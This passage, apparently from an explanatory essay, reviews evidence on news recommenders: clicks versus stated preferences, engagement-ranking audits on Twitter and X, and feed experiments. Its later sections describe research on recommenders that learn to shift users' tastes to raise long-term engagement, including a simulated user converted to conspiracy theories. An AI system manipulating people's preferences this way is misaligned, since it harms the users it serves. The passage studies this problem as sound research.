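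Surprisingly few clicks were on stories the app had recommended to that user. Park could match 11,440 clicks to a list of recommendations for the same user on the same day, and 11.3 per cent were on a story in that list. If the app had filled each list at random from all the stories it recommended to anyone that day, the expected share would have been 9.1 per cent. The difference is 2.2 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.6 to 4.4. The recommender did somewhat better with the first five stories in each list, which included 5.0 per cent of the clicked articles, against an expected 3.4 per cent.

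Most clicks came from elsewhere in the app, with 65 per cent from headline areas and another 14 per cent from category pages. Clicks therefore depended heavily on which stories appeared in the headline areas. Park also can't tell how much of the recommender's small advantage came from personalisation, since a major story may appear both in the headlines and in many people's recommendations.

### Are readers' tastes narrower than their recommendations?

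Clicks in Park's app were much less varied than recommendations. The largest category made up 37 per cent of the recommended stories and 69 per cent of the clicks. Part of this gap comes from comparing long lists of recommendations with short lists of clicks, so it is not clear evidence that readers refuse the variety the app offers.

Park measured variety with normalised entropy, which runs from 0, when all the stories are in one category, to 1, when they are spread evenly over the categories that appear. A user who has opened only one story scores 0, however broad their tastes, while the sixty recommendations that user may have received could easily score high. To make the comparison fair, Park repeatedly drew random samples from each user's recommendations, each containing as many stories as the user had opened. This adjustment reduced the average gap between recommendations and clicks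 from 0.29 to 0.03 among users with at least five clicks, and to 0.01 among those with at least ten.

Some of the narrowing remained on other measures. A reader who divides clicks evenly between two categories gets the same perfect score on this version of entropy as one who divides them evenly among eight, so it can miss a difference in range. Park therefore also measured how concentrated the stories were. Among 251 users with fuller records, the largest category's share was about seven percentage points higher in a user's clicks than in an equal number of recommendations. Readers' tastes may explain this, but the headline areas may also explain it if they were full of stories from a few categories.

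The study covers a single app, so its figures may not hold for others. The logs record which lists the app generated, but not whether users scrolled far enough to see them or had already clicked on the same stories earlier that day. Users may have ignored a recommended story for either reason, so the low share of clicks on recommended stories doesn't show that the recommendations failed to match readers' tastes.

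### Do readers recognise themselves?

Readers can also judge the recommendations a system makes from their clicks. In *I must have clicked on something* (*Journalism Practice*, 2025), Einarsson, Petrucci and colleagues asked 24 readers of Ekstra Bladet, a Danish tabloid, to do this. Each person used a new account on the newspaper's site for two weeks. The researchers then showed them recommendations from collaborative filtering and content-based filtering, based on their own reading, along with lists of the most-read articles for comparison. After individual interviews, participants compared their recommendations in groups.

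These readers recognised themselves only partly in their recommendations. Most liked the idea of seeing more of what interested them, but the recommendations often missed distinctions that mattered to them. One football fan called hers "way off" because they featured FCK, a Copenhagen club she disliked. A Formula 1 fan wanted more motor racing. He had little interest in entertainment news but sometimes opened an entertainment story out of curiosity, though never at the office. A young man said he had read one article about gay men in long-term relationships with women and then received recommendations for nude pictures for several days.

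Participants tended to blame themselves when the recommendations were wrong. An error filled one list with automatically generated articles about house sales. Some people dismissed the list as irrelevant, but others wondered whether they had clicked on something without noticing, and one remembered that a neighbour had recently sold a house. If people can see a connection to themselves in a list that appeared by mistake, then seeing one in a more plausible list is weak evidence that it fits them.

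The study involved 24 readers of one newspaper, so it can't show how often recommendations fail to match readers' preferences. Einarsson and colleagues also acknowledge that asking people to explain why each article was relevant may have made personal relevance seem more important than it usually is. But the football fan's complaint is hard to attribute to the interview. Her clicks had shown that she liked football, but the recommender couldn't identify the club she hated without being told.

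### What is a click good evidence for?

A click is good evidence that someone noticed a headline and found it worth opening at that moment, given what else was on the screen. A long history of clicks can show which broad subjects a person keeps returning to, especially if the stories appeared in varied positions on the page. This helps predict what the person will open next on a similar page. Skipping a story is weaker evidence of a reader's preferences, and almost no evidence if the story never appeared on the screen.

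Collecting more clicks reduces some errors but not others. Accidental taps are scattered across many stories, so they have little effect on the totals once there are thousands of clicks. Prominent positions and vague headlines consistently draw extra clicks to the stories that have them. They will distort a million clicks as much as a thousand, and a site's staff may have more confidence in the larger sample.

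Even an accurate record of what people open doesn't show how important they think each story is. In a passage quoted by Nieman Lab, Kim Christian Schrøder, who studied news audiences at the Reuters Institute, writes that people often click on amusing or trivial stories but keep "a clear sense of what is trivial and what matters". A click on gossip looks the same in the log as a click on a council investigation. To learn which click readers would want a recommender to act on, researchers have to ask, as they did in an audit of Twitter.

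## Do readers approve of what engagement ranking selects for them?

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) reports an audit in which 806 Twitter users in the United States judged posts from their own timelines in February 2023. Twitter normally ranked posts by predicted engagement, but users could switch to a chronological timeline, which showed the latest posts from accounts they followed. The researchers collected the first ten posts, excluding advertisements, that each timeline would have shown a user at that moment. A browser extension hid the page during collection so that users didn't see the posts early.

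Users then went through all the posts, about twenty per person, in random order. For each post, they said whether they wanted to be shown others like it (yes, no or indifferent). They also judged how angry, sad, anxious or happy the author seemed and how the post made them feel. If they considered a post political, they said which way it leaned, whether its author was hostile to the opposing side, and how it made them feel about each side.

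Someone who follows angry commentators will see angry posts under almost any ranking. Comparing the engagement-ranked timeline with a chronological one helps to separate what the algorithm adds from what users chose by following accounts. The separation is incomplete because people also follow accounts that the algorithm has shown them.

### How large were the differences?

Milli and colleagues give their results in standard deviations, a measure of how widely answers spread around their average:

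difference = (average in engagement timeline − average in chronological timeline) ÷ standard deviation in chronological timeline

An invented example shows the scale of the effects in the audit. Suppose users rate 100 chronological posts and answer yes to 50, are indifferent to 30 and answer no to 20. Counting these answers as 1, 0 and −1 gives an average of 0.30 and a standard deviation of 0.78. A rise of 0.06 standard deviations would then be about 0.05 points, as if five posts had moved from indifferent to yes. A fall of 0.18 standard deviations would be about 0.14 points, as if 14 posts had each dropped by one step.

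| Measure | Posts | Engagement timeline compared with chronological, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| User wants to see posts like this | All | +0.06 |
| User wants to see posts like this | Political | −0.18 |
| Author's anger | All | +0.47 |
| Author's anger | Political | +0.75 |
| User's anger after reading | All | +0.27 |
| User's happiness after reading | All | +0.12 |
| Partisanship of the post | Political | +0.24 |
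| Author's hostility to the opposing side | Political | +0.24 |
| User's opinion of the other side | Political | −0.17 |
| User's opinion of their own side | Political | +0.08 |

For example, if one in five political posts in the chronological timeline were hostile, a rise of 0.24 standard deviations would bring the share to about three in ten.

Users liked the engagement-ranked posts slightly more overall, so the audit doesn't show that engagement ranking generally chooses badly. But it chose political posts that they wanted less, so the overall gain must have come from posts on other subjects or from a different mix of political and other posts. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the engagement timeline. That ranking therefore did better on revealed preferences but, for political posts, worse on stated ones.

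The researchers had expected the engagement timeline to leave people happier and less angry, because platforms test whether their rankings keep users coming back. People did feel happier, but they also felt angrier, sadder and more anxious. Users may have misjudged some authors' emotions, but the researchers found a similar pattern when they had GPT-4, a language model, label the posts instead.

The audit's participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in a national survey. Answering questions about twenty posts in a row is also tiring, and differs from normal use, where people scroll past most posts. Twitter has since become X and changed its ranking. The algorithm predicted ten kinds of engagement in April 2023, while the one X described in 2026 predicts fifteen actions. The audit is good evidence about Twitter in early 2023, but its figures may not hold for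 X today.

### What would users' own ratings produce?

Milli and colleagues also used the ratings to simulate a third timeline of the ten posts each user most wanted to see, out of the roughly twenty they had rated. It contained less anger, sadness and anxiety than the engagement timeline, and its political posts were less partisan and hostile.

Nearly all of the reduction in hostility came from removing attacks on the user's own side, while attacks on the other side remained about as common. A Democrat's simulated timeline would tend to lose a Republican's post mocking Democrats but keep a Democrat's post mocking Republicans. It would also contain fewer posts from Republicans in general, which explains most of the fall in partisanship.

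This could mean that people care more about seeing posts from their own political side than about civility, but they had few posts to choose from, and the engagement algorithm had picked about half of them. Some users might have welcomed a polite post from an opponent if there had been one. With only three possible ratings, many posts must have tied, and the simulation broke ties at random. When the researchers broke ties in favour of less hostile posts, hostility fell sharply and users did not see more posts from their own side.

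Earlier work on Facebook by Agan and colleagues had found the opposite for groups defined by race or religion. Ranking by engagement showed people more from their own group than ranking by stated preferences did. Milli and colleagues suggest that favouring one's political side may be partly deliberate, whereas the bias on Facebook seemed more automatic.

No one used the simulated timeline. Its posts were bound to get high ratings because the researchers had selected them for their ratings. The simulation can therefore show what such a timeline would contain, but not whether people would be more satisfied after using it for a month.

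### Choosing for oneself and choosing for others

Kim and colleagues compared what young American adults engaged with and what they said they valued. Participants first had one minute to scroll through eight real Facebook posts in a mock feed and react as they normally would. Some posts came from sources that NewsGuard, a company that rates news outlets, considers reliable. Others came from unreliable, conspiratorial or strongly partisan sources. Participants then saw eight other posts from the same kinds of source and divided ten coins among them, giving more coins to the kinds of post they wanted in an ideal feed.

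People gave significantly more coins to the high-quality sources but did not engage with them more. Kim and colleagues counted someone as having a gap between engagement and coins if they engaged with low-quality news in the mock feed and then gave that category one coin or none. This test is loose, because ten coins spread evenly over eight posts come to 1.25 each, so a person who gives a post one coin has hardly rejected it. The researchers also excluded four people who showed no gap, because they wanted to learn how people explain it, so their results don't show how common the gap is.

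Twenty people aged 19 to 24 went on to an interview, where they built a feed for an imaginary user by ranking or discarding fifteen posts. They could choose a liberal activist, an undecided 18-year-old or a young conservative as the user. The researchers then showed them the same posts ranked by the reactions they had received on Facebook. The participants' feeds put reliable sources nearer the top and resembled the engagement ranking less than randomly ordered feeds did.

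Most participants found their own feeds more satisfying, and one called the engagement-ranked feed a "war zone". But people often like what they have made themselves, and the engagement ranking was crude. It ordered posts by total reactions and ignored the imaginary user's tastes, which a real recommender would have considered.

Four of the twenty built feeds much like the engagement ranking. Two did so deliberately, including one who reasoned that a company wants to "get them to stay on the website as long as possible". The other two wanted an educational and trustworthy feed but didn't know which outlets were reliable. A recommender that followed such readers' choices post by post would not give them the feed they wanted.

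The young adults' feeds mixed left-leaning and right-leaning sources about as much as the engagement ranking did. One person put Fox News and CNN side by side so that the imaginary user would not hear only one view. Feeds based on the Twitter users' ratings, by contrast, had left out many posts from the other side. Several differences between the studies could explain this. For example, Kim and colleagues had deliberately balanced their pool of posts. The young adults were also choosing for someone else, while the Twitter users were choosing for themselves. Kim and colleagues used imaginary users partly to make participants less anxious about looking good, but this may also have encouraged them to choose what they thought a person ought to read.

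The same difficulty affects a survey of 511 American adults by Rathje and colleagues, *People Think That Social Media Platforms Do (but Should Not) Amplify Divisive Content*. The sample matched the national population by age, gender and race or ethnicity. Most respondents thought that divisive, negative and false content was likely to spread widely on social media but should not, and that accurate, nuanced and educational content should spread widely but was unlikely to. These views varied little with respondents' politics.

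The survey is good evidence that Americans disapprove of what they believe platforms amplify. It is weaker evidence of what they want to read, because a person can enjoy a celebrity quarrel and still think it shouldn't reach millions of people. The categories also make agreement easy, since few people would say that misinformation should spread, though they may disagree about which posts are misinformation. Milli and colleagues avoided much of this problem by asking users about particular posts in their own timelines.

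### What happens when researchers change a real feed?

Ratings measure what people think of a post when they are asked. To learn whether a different ranking leaves people more satisfied, researchers have to change the feeds people use and wait to see the effect.

For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) paid American users of X to keep a randomly assigned feed, either algorithmic or chronological, for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023, and 4,965 people finished. Among those who had previously used the chronological feed, 82 per cent of those switched to the algorithmic feed used X at least as much as before, compared with 77 per cent of those who kept the chronological one. Overall engagement was also 0.14 standard deviations higher among those who switched than among those who didn't.

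Wellbeing did not change significantly with the extra engagement, or when people moved from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one. But the researchers measured wellbeing by asking people how satisfied they were with their lives. A feed could annoy someone every day without changing their answer much, so this is only weak evidence that the two feeds were equally satisfying.

In the largest of the recent experiments, reported in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) asked people more directly about their experiences. They tested five alternative rankings on Facebook, Reddit and X over six months around the 2024 presidential election. The 9,386 participants installed a browser extension that rearranged, removed or added posts before the page appeared. A control group also used the extension, but it left the platforms' ranking unchanged.

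Two of the rankings moved up posts and comments that an automated classifier scored as compassionate, curious or well reasoned, and one of these also moved down insults and outrage. A third replaced political posts with ones that a language model predicted both Republicans and Democrats would value. The fourth added posts that went against political stereotypes, such as a liberal taking a typically conservative position. The last, called Add News, inserted stories on subjects that interested the user from 95 credible outlets with a range of political leanings, raising news to as much as 15 per cent of the feed.

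Taken together, the new rankings reduced the time people spent on Facebook by about 22 seconds a day and on Reddit by 12 seconds, but increased it on X by 19 seconds. X's own ranking was not getting as much of people's time as it could, since outsiders increased that time by making the feed more constructive. Engagement ranking can therefore fall short even on a measure that matters to the company.

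Users' experiences became slightly worse. Stray and colleagues asked users whether, in the past two weeks, they had made a meaningful connection with others, learned something useful, seen something that affected them negatively, or seen content they considered bad for the world. An index of the answers fell by 0.038 standard deviations. Add News lowered it most, by 0.068, followed by the ranking that challenged stereotypes, by 0.064. The ranking that moved down insults and outrage did not lower it significantly.

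The Add News result makes it harder to take survey answers at face value. People say that accurate and educational content should spread, yet those who received more credible news reported worse experiences and did no better on a test of news knowledge. Stray and colleagues point out that news can be upsetting and that the added posts came from accounts people hadn't chosen to follow. The questions about their experience may also not capture everything readers value. Someone who reads a distressing report about a war might say that it affected them negatively and still be glad to have read it.

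These effects are very small. The extension also worked only on desktop computers, while most people use social media mainly on their phones. Only 3,739 participants answered the final survey, although the researchers found no sign that people dropped out more often under one ranking than another.

Experiments offer mixed evidence on whether a feed can become less hostile without losing engagement. In 2024, a Stanford-led team reordered the X feeds of 1,256 Democrats and Republicans to make the most hostile political posts less visible, according to ScienceBlog's *Algorithms Can Pull Us Apart*. Milli and colleagues report that this did not reduce how much people liked and shared posts. But a separate field experiment, which Stray and colleagues cite, found that toxic content increases engagement, so it is still uncertain how much engagement a platform would lose by removing it.

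The other experiment took place on Bluesky, a smaller social network where researchers can supply their own ranking. *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election* (2026), by William Brady and colleagues, assigned 2,000 American partisans to one of three feeds for eight weeks. The first ranked posts by engagement, the second was chronological, and the third gave less weight to extreme political users. Northwestern University (2026), where Brady works, reports that the third feed amplified divisive and toxic posts less without harming users' overall experience.

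However, the participants differed from ordinary Bluesky users. In the referees' reports that *Nature* published with the paper, one referee objected that the plan was to pay people to open new, anonymous accounts. Their feeds would lack the friends, relatives and colleagues who make up much of normal social media. The plan also required participants to log in at least twice a day, so they couldn't show dissatisfaction by staying away.

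### Is the ranking at fault, or the answers?

The difference between what people engage with and what they say they want has two possible explanations. Engagement ranking may fail readers by exploiting reactions they would rather not have. Or people may describe nobler tastes than they have, and their behaviour may be the more accurate guide, because reading a post takes time they could have spent on something else, while a survey answer requires no such sacrifice.

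People do seem to give high-minded answers when asked about society or about someone else's feed. The survey by Rathje and colleagues and the feeds for imaginary users both fit that explanation fairly well. Add News does too, since we might expect people who truly wanted more serious news to enjoy receiving it.

The Twitter ratings are harder to explain in this way. Users trying to appear fair-minded would have turned down attacks on both sides, but these users mainly turned down attacks on their own. They also rated the engagement-ranked posts slightly higher overall, which we would not expect from people pretending to be too serious for social media. Their answers seem to be fairly frank reports of what they enjoyed seeing. If so, the lower ratings for political posts count against the ranking, though only modestly.

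People would not necessarily be happier with a different feed. None of these field experiments found a clear gain in satisfaction or wellbeing when researchers replaced engagement ranking, and the largest found a slight loss. But the new feeds either followed the researchers' ideas about what would be good for political life or put the newest posts first, so none ranked posts by what each user had asked for. People could dislike an unrequested story from an unfamiliar newspaper and still prefer a feed built from their own answers about what they want to see.

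A better test would randomly assign people to a feed ranked by predictions of their own ratings, keep it in place for several months, then measure their satisfaction and whether they still used it. Platform staff at the workshop described by Cunningham and colleagues agreed that using survey answers in ranking can help retain users, which suggests that the answers reflect more than good intentions. The test would still not show whether a person who clicks on one thing and asks for another has a single preference to satisfy.

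### Would the same be true on a news site?

All of these experiments concern social feeds, where the posts that users disliked often came from activists, politicians or strangers. A newspaper's recommender, choosing among the paper's own articles, might favour crime and celebrities over council news, but those articles contain far fewer insults than social media posts do. The fall of 0.18 standard deviations for political posts on Twitter is therefore weak evidence of how readers would rate political articles on a newspaper's site.

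The study of Sogou NewsFeed by Lu and colleagues is closer to that setting. It found a similar conflict, with clicks favouring the stories that people liked less, but without the political hostility. The experiment was too small to show how often a working news recommender favours stories that its readers like less.

The experiments bear on the news people get through social media. Gauthier and colleagues found that news organisations supplied 27 per cent of the posts in X's chronological feed but only 11 per cent in the algorithmic one. Since the chronological feed contains posts from accounts that people follow, the algorithm was showing users much less from outlets they had chosen. This may partly suit readers, because newspapers post throughout the day and a chronological feed can give them more space than someone who follows one for its major stories wants.

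A publisher could adapt the Twitter audit by mixing ten stories from its recommender with ten from its editors' front page and asking readers which ones they wanted to see. If readers preferred the editors' political stories but the recommender's sports stories, the publisher would know that clicks were a poor guide to which political stories readers wanted. A single score for all topics could hide this difference, as it would have on Twitter.

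## Do readers know what news they want?

A publisher that asks readers which stories they want assumes that they know. There are four reasons to doubt this. Readers may be mistaken about their own tastes. They may have no opinion until someone asks, and then make one up. They may want things that conflict, such as reading another celebrity story and going to bed early. And they may want what a recommender has accustomed them to.

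If readers have stable tastes but misreport them, a recommender should rely more on their clicks than on what they say they want. If their wishes conflict, clicks may record a wish they would rather resist. If the recommender changes their tastes, neither their clicks nor what they say is independent evidence that it serves them well.

### Can people explain their own choices?

*Telling More Than We Can Know*, a 1977 review by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, is the best-known case against trusting people's accounts of themselves. In one of their experiments, shoppers compared four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. They tended to prefer the pair on the far right, but none gave its position as a reason. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often can't observe what causes their judgements, so they offer an explanation that sounds plausible.

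People will even defend a choice they didn't make. In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed people pairs of photographs and asked which face was more attractive. Sometimes the researchers used sleight of hand to give people the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Most people missed the swap, and some praised details that only the rejected face had. The researchers called this choice blindness. Similarly, some of the Danish newspaper readers found personal reasons for a list of house sales that had appeared by mistake.

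These experiments give more reason to doubt people's explanations of their choices than their reports of what they like. A reader who is wrong about why they opened a story can still be right that they enjoyed it. The shoppers also had no real difference to detect, and the people choosing between faces had little at stake.

### Do people secretly prefer bad news?

In a 2026 survey of 48 markets, about four in ten people said they often or sometimes avoid the news, and many of them blamed its negativity. *News Consumption in the Digital Age* (Capozza, Haaland and colleagues, 2026), a review of economic research, reports this finding alongside evidence that negative headlines can attract clicks. One explanation for this apparent conflict is that people describe their own preferences inaccurately.

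In *Consumer Demand for Cynical and Negative News Frames*, Trussler and Soroka (2013) tested this with about 100 students at McGill University in Montreal. They gave the students a few minutes to read whatever they liked from a page of 30 political stories, and recorded which ones they opened. They had told the students that the reading was to calibrate equipment that would track their eye movements during television news, but there was no eye tracking. Afterwards, the students said whether they thought the media were too negative and cynical about politicians.

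The paper reports that students opened 10.5 per cent of the negative stories they were shown and 8.5 per cent of the positive ones. However, the counts in its table give 9.5 per cent for negative stories (141 of 1,483) and 11.0 per cent for neutral ones (66 of 601), so students opened neutral stories at the highest rate. After allowing for position on the page, Trussler and Soroka estimated that students were about a quarter less likely to open a positive story than a negative one, but the difference was not statistically significant by the usual standard.

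Students who thought the media too negative were about as likely as other students to open negative stories. This does not show that people who ask for good news choose bad news, and a study of this size could easily have missed a moderate link. The survey question was about how the media treat politicians, not what students wanted to read. Several of the headlines concerned an alleged scheme to stop people voting in a Canadian election, and someone tired of cynical coverage could still have a good reason to open those stories.

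Larger studies disagree about how much negativity attracts readers. *Negativity Drives Online News Consumption* analysed 22,743 randomised trials at Upworthy, a website known for viral stories, and found that negative words in headlines increased clicks. But *Rethinking the Negativity Bias Online* covered more than 150,000 headline tests on 398 news platforms and found no effect on average, with large differences between platforms. In accompanying experiments, people looking for credible information took negative language as a sign of manipulation and were less drawn to it, while the same language could make a story more appealing to people looking for enjoyment. A reader may therefore like negative headlines on one site, avoid them on another, and still know what they want from each.

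There is better evidence that some people are consistently more drawn to bad news than others. *Negativity Biases Online* (Noh and Soroka, 2025) followed about 25,000 users of the news app SmartNews for six months. The data covered the stories in each person's feed as well as the ones they opened, which helps to separate people's preferences from what they were shown. The study found that users differed persistently in how often they chose negative stories, and that their personalised feeds, which reflected their earlier choices, differed in a similar way.

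*Individual-level differences in negativity biases in news selection*, which used surveys in the United States, Canada and Sweden, found that some differences in how much people favour negative news persisted over time. A feed that keeps offering someone bad news could help to sustain the habit, but a recommender is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the surveys asked people to choose between headlines outside any personalised feed. Clicks can therefore reveal a stable taste that a person might not report, though they don't show whether the person is glad to have it.

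### Do people make up preferences when asked?

In 1971, the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic offered people pairs of bets with nearly the same expected value. One bet might give a 99 per cent chance of winning $4, and the other a 33 per cent chance of winning $16, with a small loss otherwise. Many people chose the safer bet but put a higher price on the riskier one. People seem to focus on the chance of winning when they choose, and on the amount when they set a price. If they had a settled ranking of the bets, the way the question was asked shouldn't matter. Slovic and others concluded that people often construct a preference while answering.

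The news that readers will pay for also differs from the news they spend time reading. Capozza and colleagues describe a study by Martin, Vasserman and Pfiffer that used near-random variation in when readers reached a paywall. It found that readers were very willing to pay for reporting on subjects such as local politics and public health, and that engagement data severely underestimated the demand for investigative journalism. Readers can spend more time on celebrity news and more money on council reporting without being inconsistent, because a subscription also pays for someone to watch the council on days when the subscriber reads about something else.

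Readers' choices also depend on the options they are given. In *News Customization with AI*, Chopra, Haaland and colleagues (2025) built an app that let people make a story simpler, more entertaining, more negative or closer to their politics while keeping the underlying event the same. According to Capozza and colleagues, the "Facts Only" version, which removed opinion, was by far the most popular, and hardly anyone asked for more negativity. But another study in their review found that viewers chose opinion programmes over straight news even when they could earn money by learning facts. Programmes also offer a presenter and a style, so people who want facts from an article may still watch opinion programmes in the evening for company.

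Some stated preferences also last too long to have been made up on the spot. Braghieri, Levy and Trachtman (2025) report in *Frictions in News Consumption* that encouraging Facebook users to actively choose which news outlets they followed led them towards less extreme news. Capozza and colleagues add that the change persisted, and that the pages people had been following were more extreme and less reliable than those they said they wanted. They attribute the gap partly to inertia and partly to mistaken beliefs about which outlets were reliable.

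Readers can have firm preferences on one subject and barely formed ones on another. A reader may be sure which football club they support but have no idea how many foreign stories they want each week. Many readers might accept whatever number a settings page starts with, whether it is five or ten. A publisher can check whether a reader has a real preference by asking about it in two different ways, some weeks apart. If the answers agree, the reader probably does.

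### A reader who wants two things

Even people who know what they want can fail to act on it. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* describes a party guest who eats nearly a whole bowl of crisps and hopes the host won't refill it (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022). A well-meaning host who judged by the nearly empty bowl would bring more.

Their model divides a user into an impulsive self, "system 1", and a reflective self, "system 2", and treats the reflective self's wishes as the user's real preferences. The platform wants to make the user happy, but it can observe only engagement, which here means the number of items the user goes through. Applied to a news site, the model has four quantities:

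- v̄ is the average value of a story to the reflective self, for as long as that self wants to read.
- W is the value of what the reader could otherwise do in the time a story takes.
- q is the chance, after each story, that the reflective self wants another.
- p is the chance that a story tempts the impulsive self to go straight on to the next. Kleinberg and colleagues call this "moreishness".

The reflective self wants to read 1/(1 − q) stories on average, and gains v̄ − W from each. Once it has had enough, the reader still can't leave until a story fails to tempt the impulsive self. This adds p/(1 − p) stories on average, each of which costs W and brings no benefit. For a whole visit, the averages are:

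stories read = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net gain = (v̄ − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The reflective self also decides whether to visit at all. It can estimate how visits usually turn out, and it stays away if the expected gain is negative.

Suppose W is 1, v̄ is 1.5 and q is 0.75, and the stories don't tempt the impulsive self, so p is 0. The reader reads four stories and gains 0.5 from each, or 2 in total. The site then adds teasing links to the end of every story, which raises p to 0.5. The reader still wants only four stories but now reads a fifth, which reduces the total gain by 1. Engagement rises by 25 per cent and the reader's gain falls by half.

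If the site raises p to two thirds, the reader goes through six stories and gains nothing. Any further increase makes a visit worse than no visit, so the reader stops coming. If a site increased p in small steps, engagement would climb steadily and then drop to zero. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that this could explain why some very heavy users suddenly delete their accounts.

### When do engagement and welfare rise together?

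The same increase in engagement can also leave readers better off. Each of the four changes in the next table raises the average visit from four stories to five.

| Change to the site | v̄ | q | p | Stories read | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5 | 0.75 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Teasing links | 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 5 | 1 |
| Reports split into thin instalments | 1.3 | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 1.5 |
| A wider range of good stories | 1.5 | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 2.5 |
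| Stories both more tempting and more valuable | 2 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 5 | 3 |

A site that records only the number of stories can't tell these changes apart. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when the most engaging content isn't the best for the user, it must either be more moreish than the best content or hold the user's interest for longer while giving less value per item, as the thin instalments do.

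Engagement works well as a proxy if no story is very moreish and all stories are about equally valuable. If p is 0 and v̄ is fixed, the net gain is (v̄ − W) times the number of stories read, so it rises with that number. A specialist newsletter may come close to meeting these conditions, but a front page that mixes investigations with celebrity quizzes probably doesn't. The last row of the table shows that stories can be both moreish and worth reading.

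Surveys can help to separate these cases if the site makes the right comparison. In the model's example with teasing links, among visits of at least three stories, longer visits leave readers better off on average, because the reflective self often stayed interested during them. A site that compared long visits with short ones might therefore conclude that the links were harmless. It would discover the loss by comparing readers' satisfaction before and after it added the links. It could also ask readers how many stories they had wanted to read, which in this example is four.

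The model assumes that anything people read after the reflective self has had enough has no value, and that what this self wants is what the whole person wants. A commuter who decides that a little gossip on the train does no harm might disagree. But there is evidence that the conflict the model describes exists. Capozza and colleagues cite an estimate by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song that self-control problems account for 31 per cent of people's social media use, or 48 minutes a day. Some users were willing to pay to keep limits on their own screen time. These figures cover social media in general, and the share may be quite different for news.

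Readers' considered preferences can also conflict. In another experiment that Capozza and colleagues review, readers put about equal weight on accuracy and on having their beliefs confirmed. A recommender can't fully satisfy readers who want both when the facts contradict their beliefs, however carefully they have thought about what they want.

### Can a recommender change what people want?

A "most read" list can be self-fulfilling, because people open stories that appear on it. The media scholar James Webster made this point in an interview with Andrews in *How Recommendations Shape Reader Preferences*. He distinguishes tastes people acquire outside the media, for example through education or work, from tastes they develop while using it.

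A recommender could change people's tastes without anyone intending it to. Suppose a site publishes fifty celebrity stories a day and two about the council. A reader who comes to like celebrity news will find more to click on, for years, than one who prefers council news. If developers train a recommender to maximise clicks over a long period, training may produce one that encourages this taste for celebrity news.

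Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, propose that developers estimate such effects before launching a recommender. Developers would first train a model on records of what users saw and chose, so that it learns how tastes change. They would then simulate the same users with the new recommender and compare the predicted tastes with two baselines: the users' original tastes, and the tastes they would develop if they were shown items at random, which the paper calls "natural" shifts. Developers could also add a penalty to the recommender's objective for moving users away from these baselines.

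Carroll and colleagues tested the idea on simulated users whose tastes drift towards whatever they expect the recommender to offer. They scored the items these users chose according to three sets of tastes, with higher scores meaning a better match:

| What the recommender maximised | Users' tastes at the time | Original tastes | Tastes after random items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate engagement | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
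| Long-term engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term engagement, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The recommender that maximised long-term engagement did best when judged by the tastes users ended up with, and worst when judged by the tastes they started with. The penalty largely prevented this but reduced engagement by 30 per cent, which a company might be reluctant to accept.

These results show that the problem is possible, not that it is common. The researchers deliberately built a simulation in which changing users' tastes would benefit the recommender, and they wrote that nobody had yet measured how much harmful influence occurs in practice. The random baseline isn't neutral either, because random selection will accustom people to celebrity news if most of the available stories are about celebrities.

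### Should the old preferences count, or the new ones?

If a recommender changes someone's tastes and the person is happy with the result, it is unclear whether the recommender has served them. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, use the example of Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories. If the system shows him some anyway, he will become a conspiracy theorist and want more. The first showing is worth −100 by his original preferences, and each later one is worth 100 by his new ones. The total is zero after two showings and positive after three, so a system that maximizes the sum of Bob's satisfaction at each moment will convert him.

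Using only Bob's final preferences would be worse, since his original objection wouldn't count. Using only his original preferences would protect him in this case, but a reader who already believed in conspiracy theories when the system learned their preferences would keep getting them even after changing their mind.

Developers could make the system maximise only the next click. It would then have no incentive to plan a conversion, but it could still influence people by accident. It would also choose clickbait, even though this loses readers' trust later. Developers could instead allow a change only if every version of Bob, before and after, considers it at least as good as having no recommender. This is safe, but in Bob's case it rules out anything that would change him. Carroll and colleagues compare eight such objectives and find that each either risks unwanted influence or is too cautious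 to be much use.

Some influence on readers' preferences is welcome. A reader who finds council news dull might keep seeing it, begin to follow the arguments and eventually be grateful. That reader's earlier and later selves disagree, just as Bob's do. Carroll and colleagues point out that the same numbers can also describe a case in which the influence seems desirable, so mathematics alone can't determine which self's preferences should count. Most people would probably ask how the change happened, including whether the news stories were true and whether the reader could easily have avoided them.

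### How large are the changes in practice?

Experiments on real platforms have found some lasting effects, but they have mostly measured political attitudes, not tastes in news. In the X experiment by Gauthier and colleagues, people who moved from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one adopted more conservative political positions. They also began to follow conservative activists and kept following them after switching the algorithm off. This is close to the effect that worries Carroll and colleagues, because the accounts people follow affect what their feeds later show.

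Other effects have been smaller or have faded. Capozza and colleagues review experiments from the 2020 American election that changed what people saw on Facebook and Instagram, including one with more than 44,000 users that tested chronological feeds. These large changes in exposure had no consistent effect on polarisation. In another experiment, researchers paid regular viewers of Fox News to watch CNN for a month. The viewers learned more about politics and moderated several of their attitudes, but most of the effect disappeared after the payments ended.

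None of this gives a reliable figure for how much news recommenders change readers' tastes. A person's politics could stay the same while they come to like celebrity gossip. The experiments also lasted weeks or months, whereas people may use the same app for years, and small effects could accumulate or fade. Noh and Soroka found lasting differences between SmartNews users, which suggests that some tastes are fairly stable, but those users already had a personalised feed.

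### Wanting only what is available

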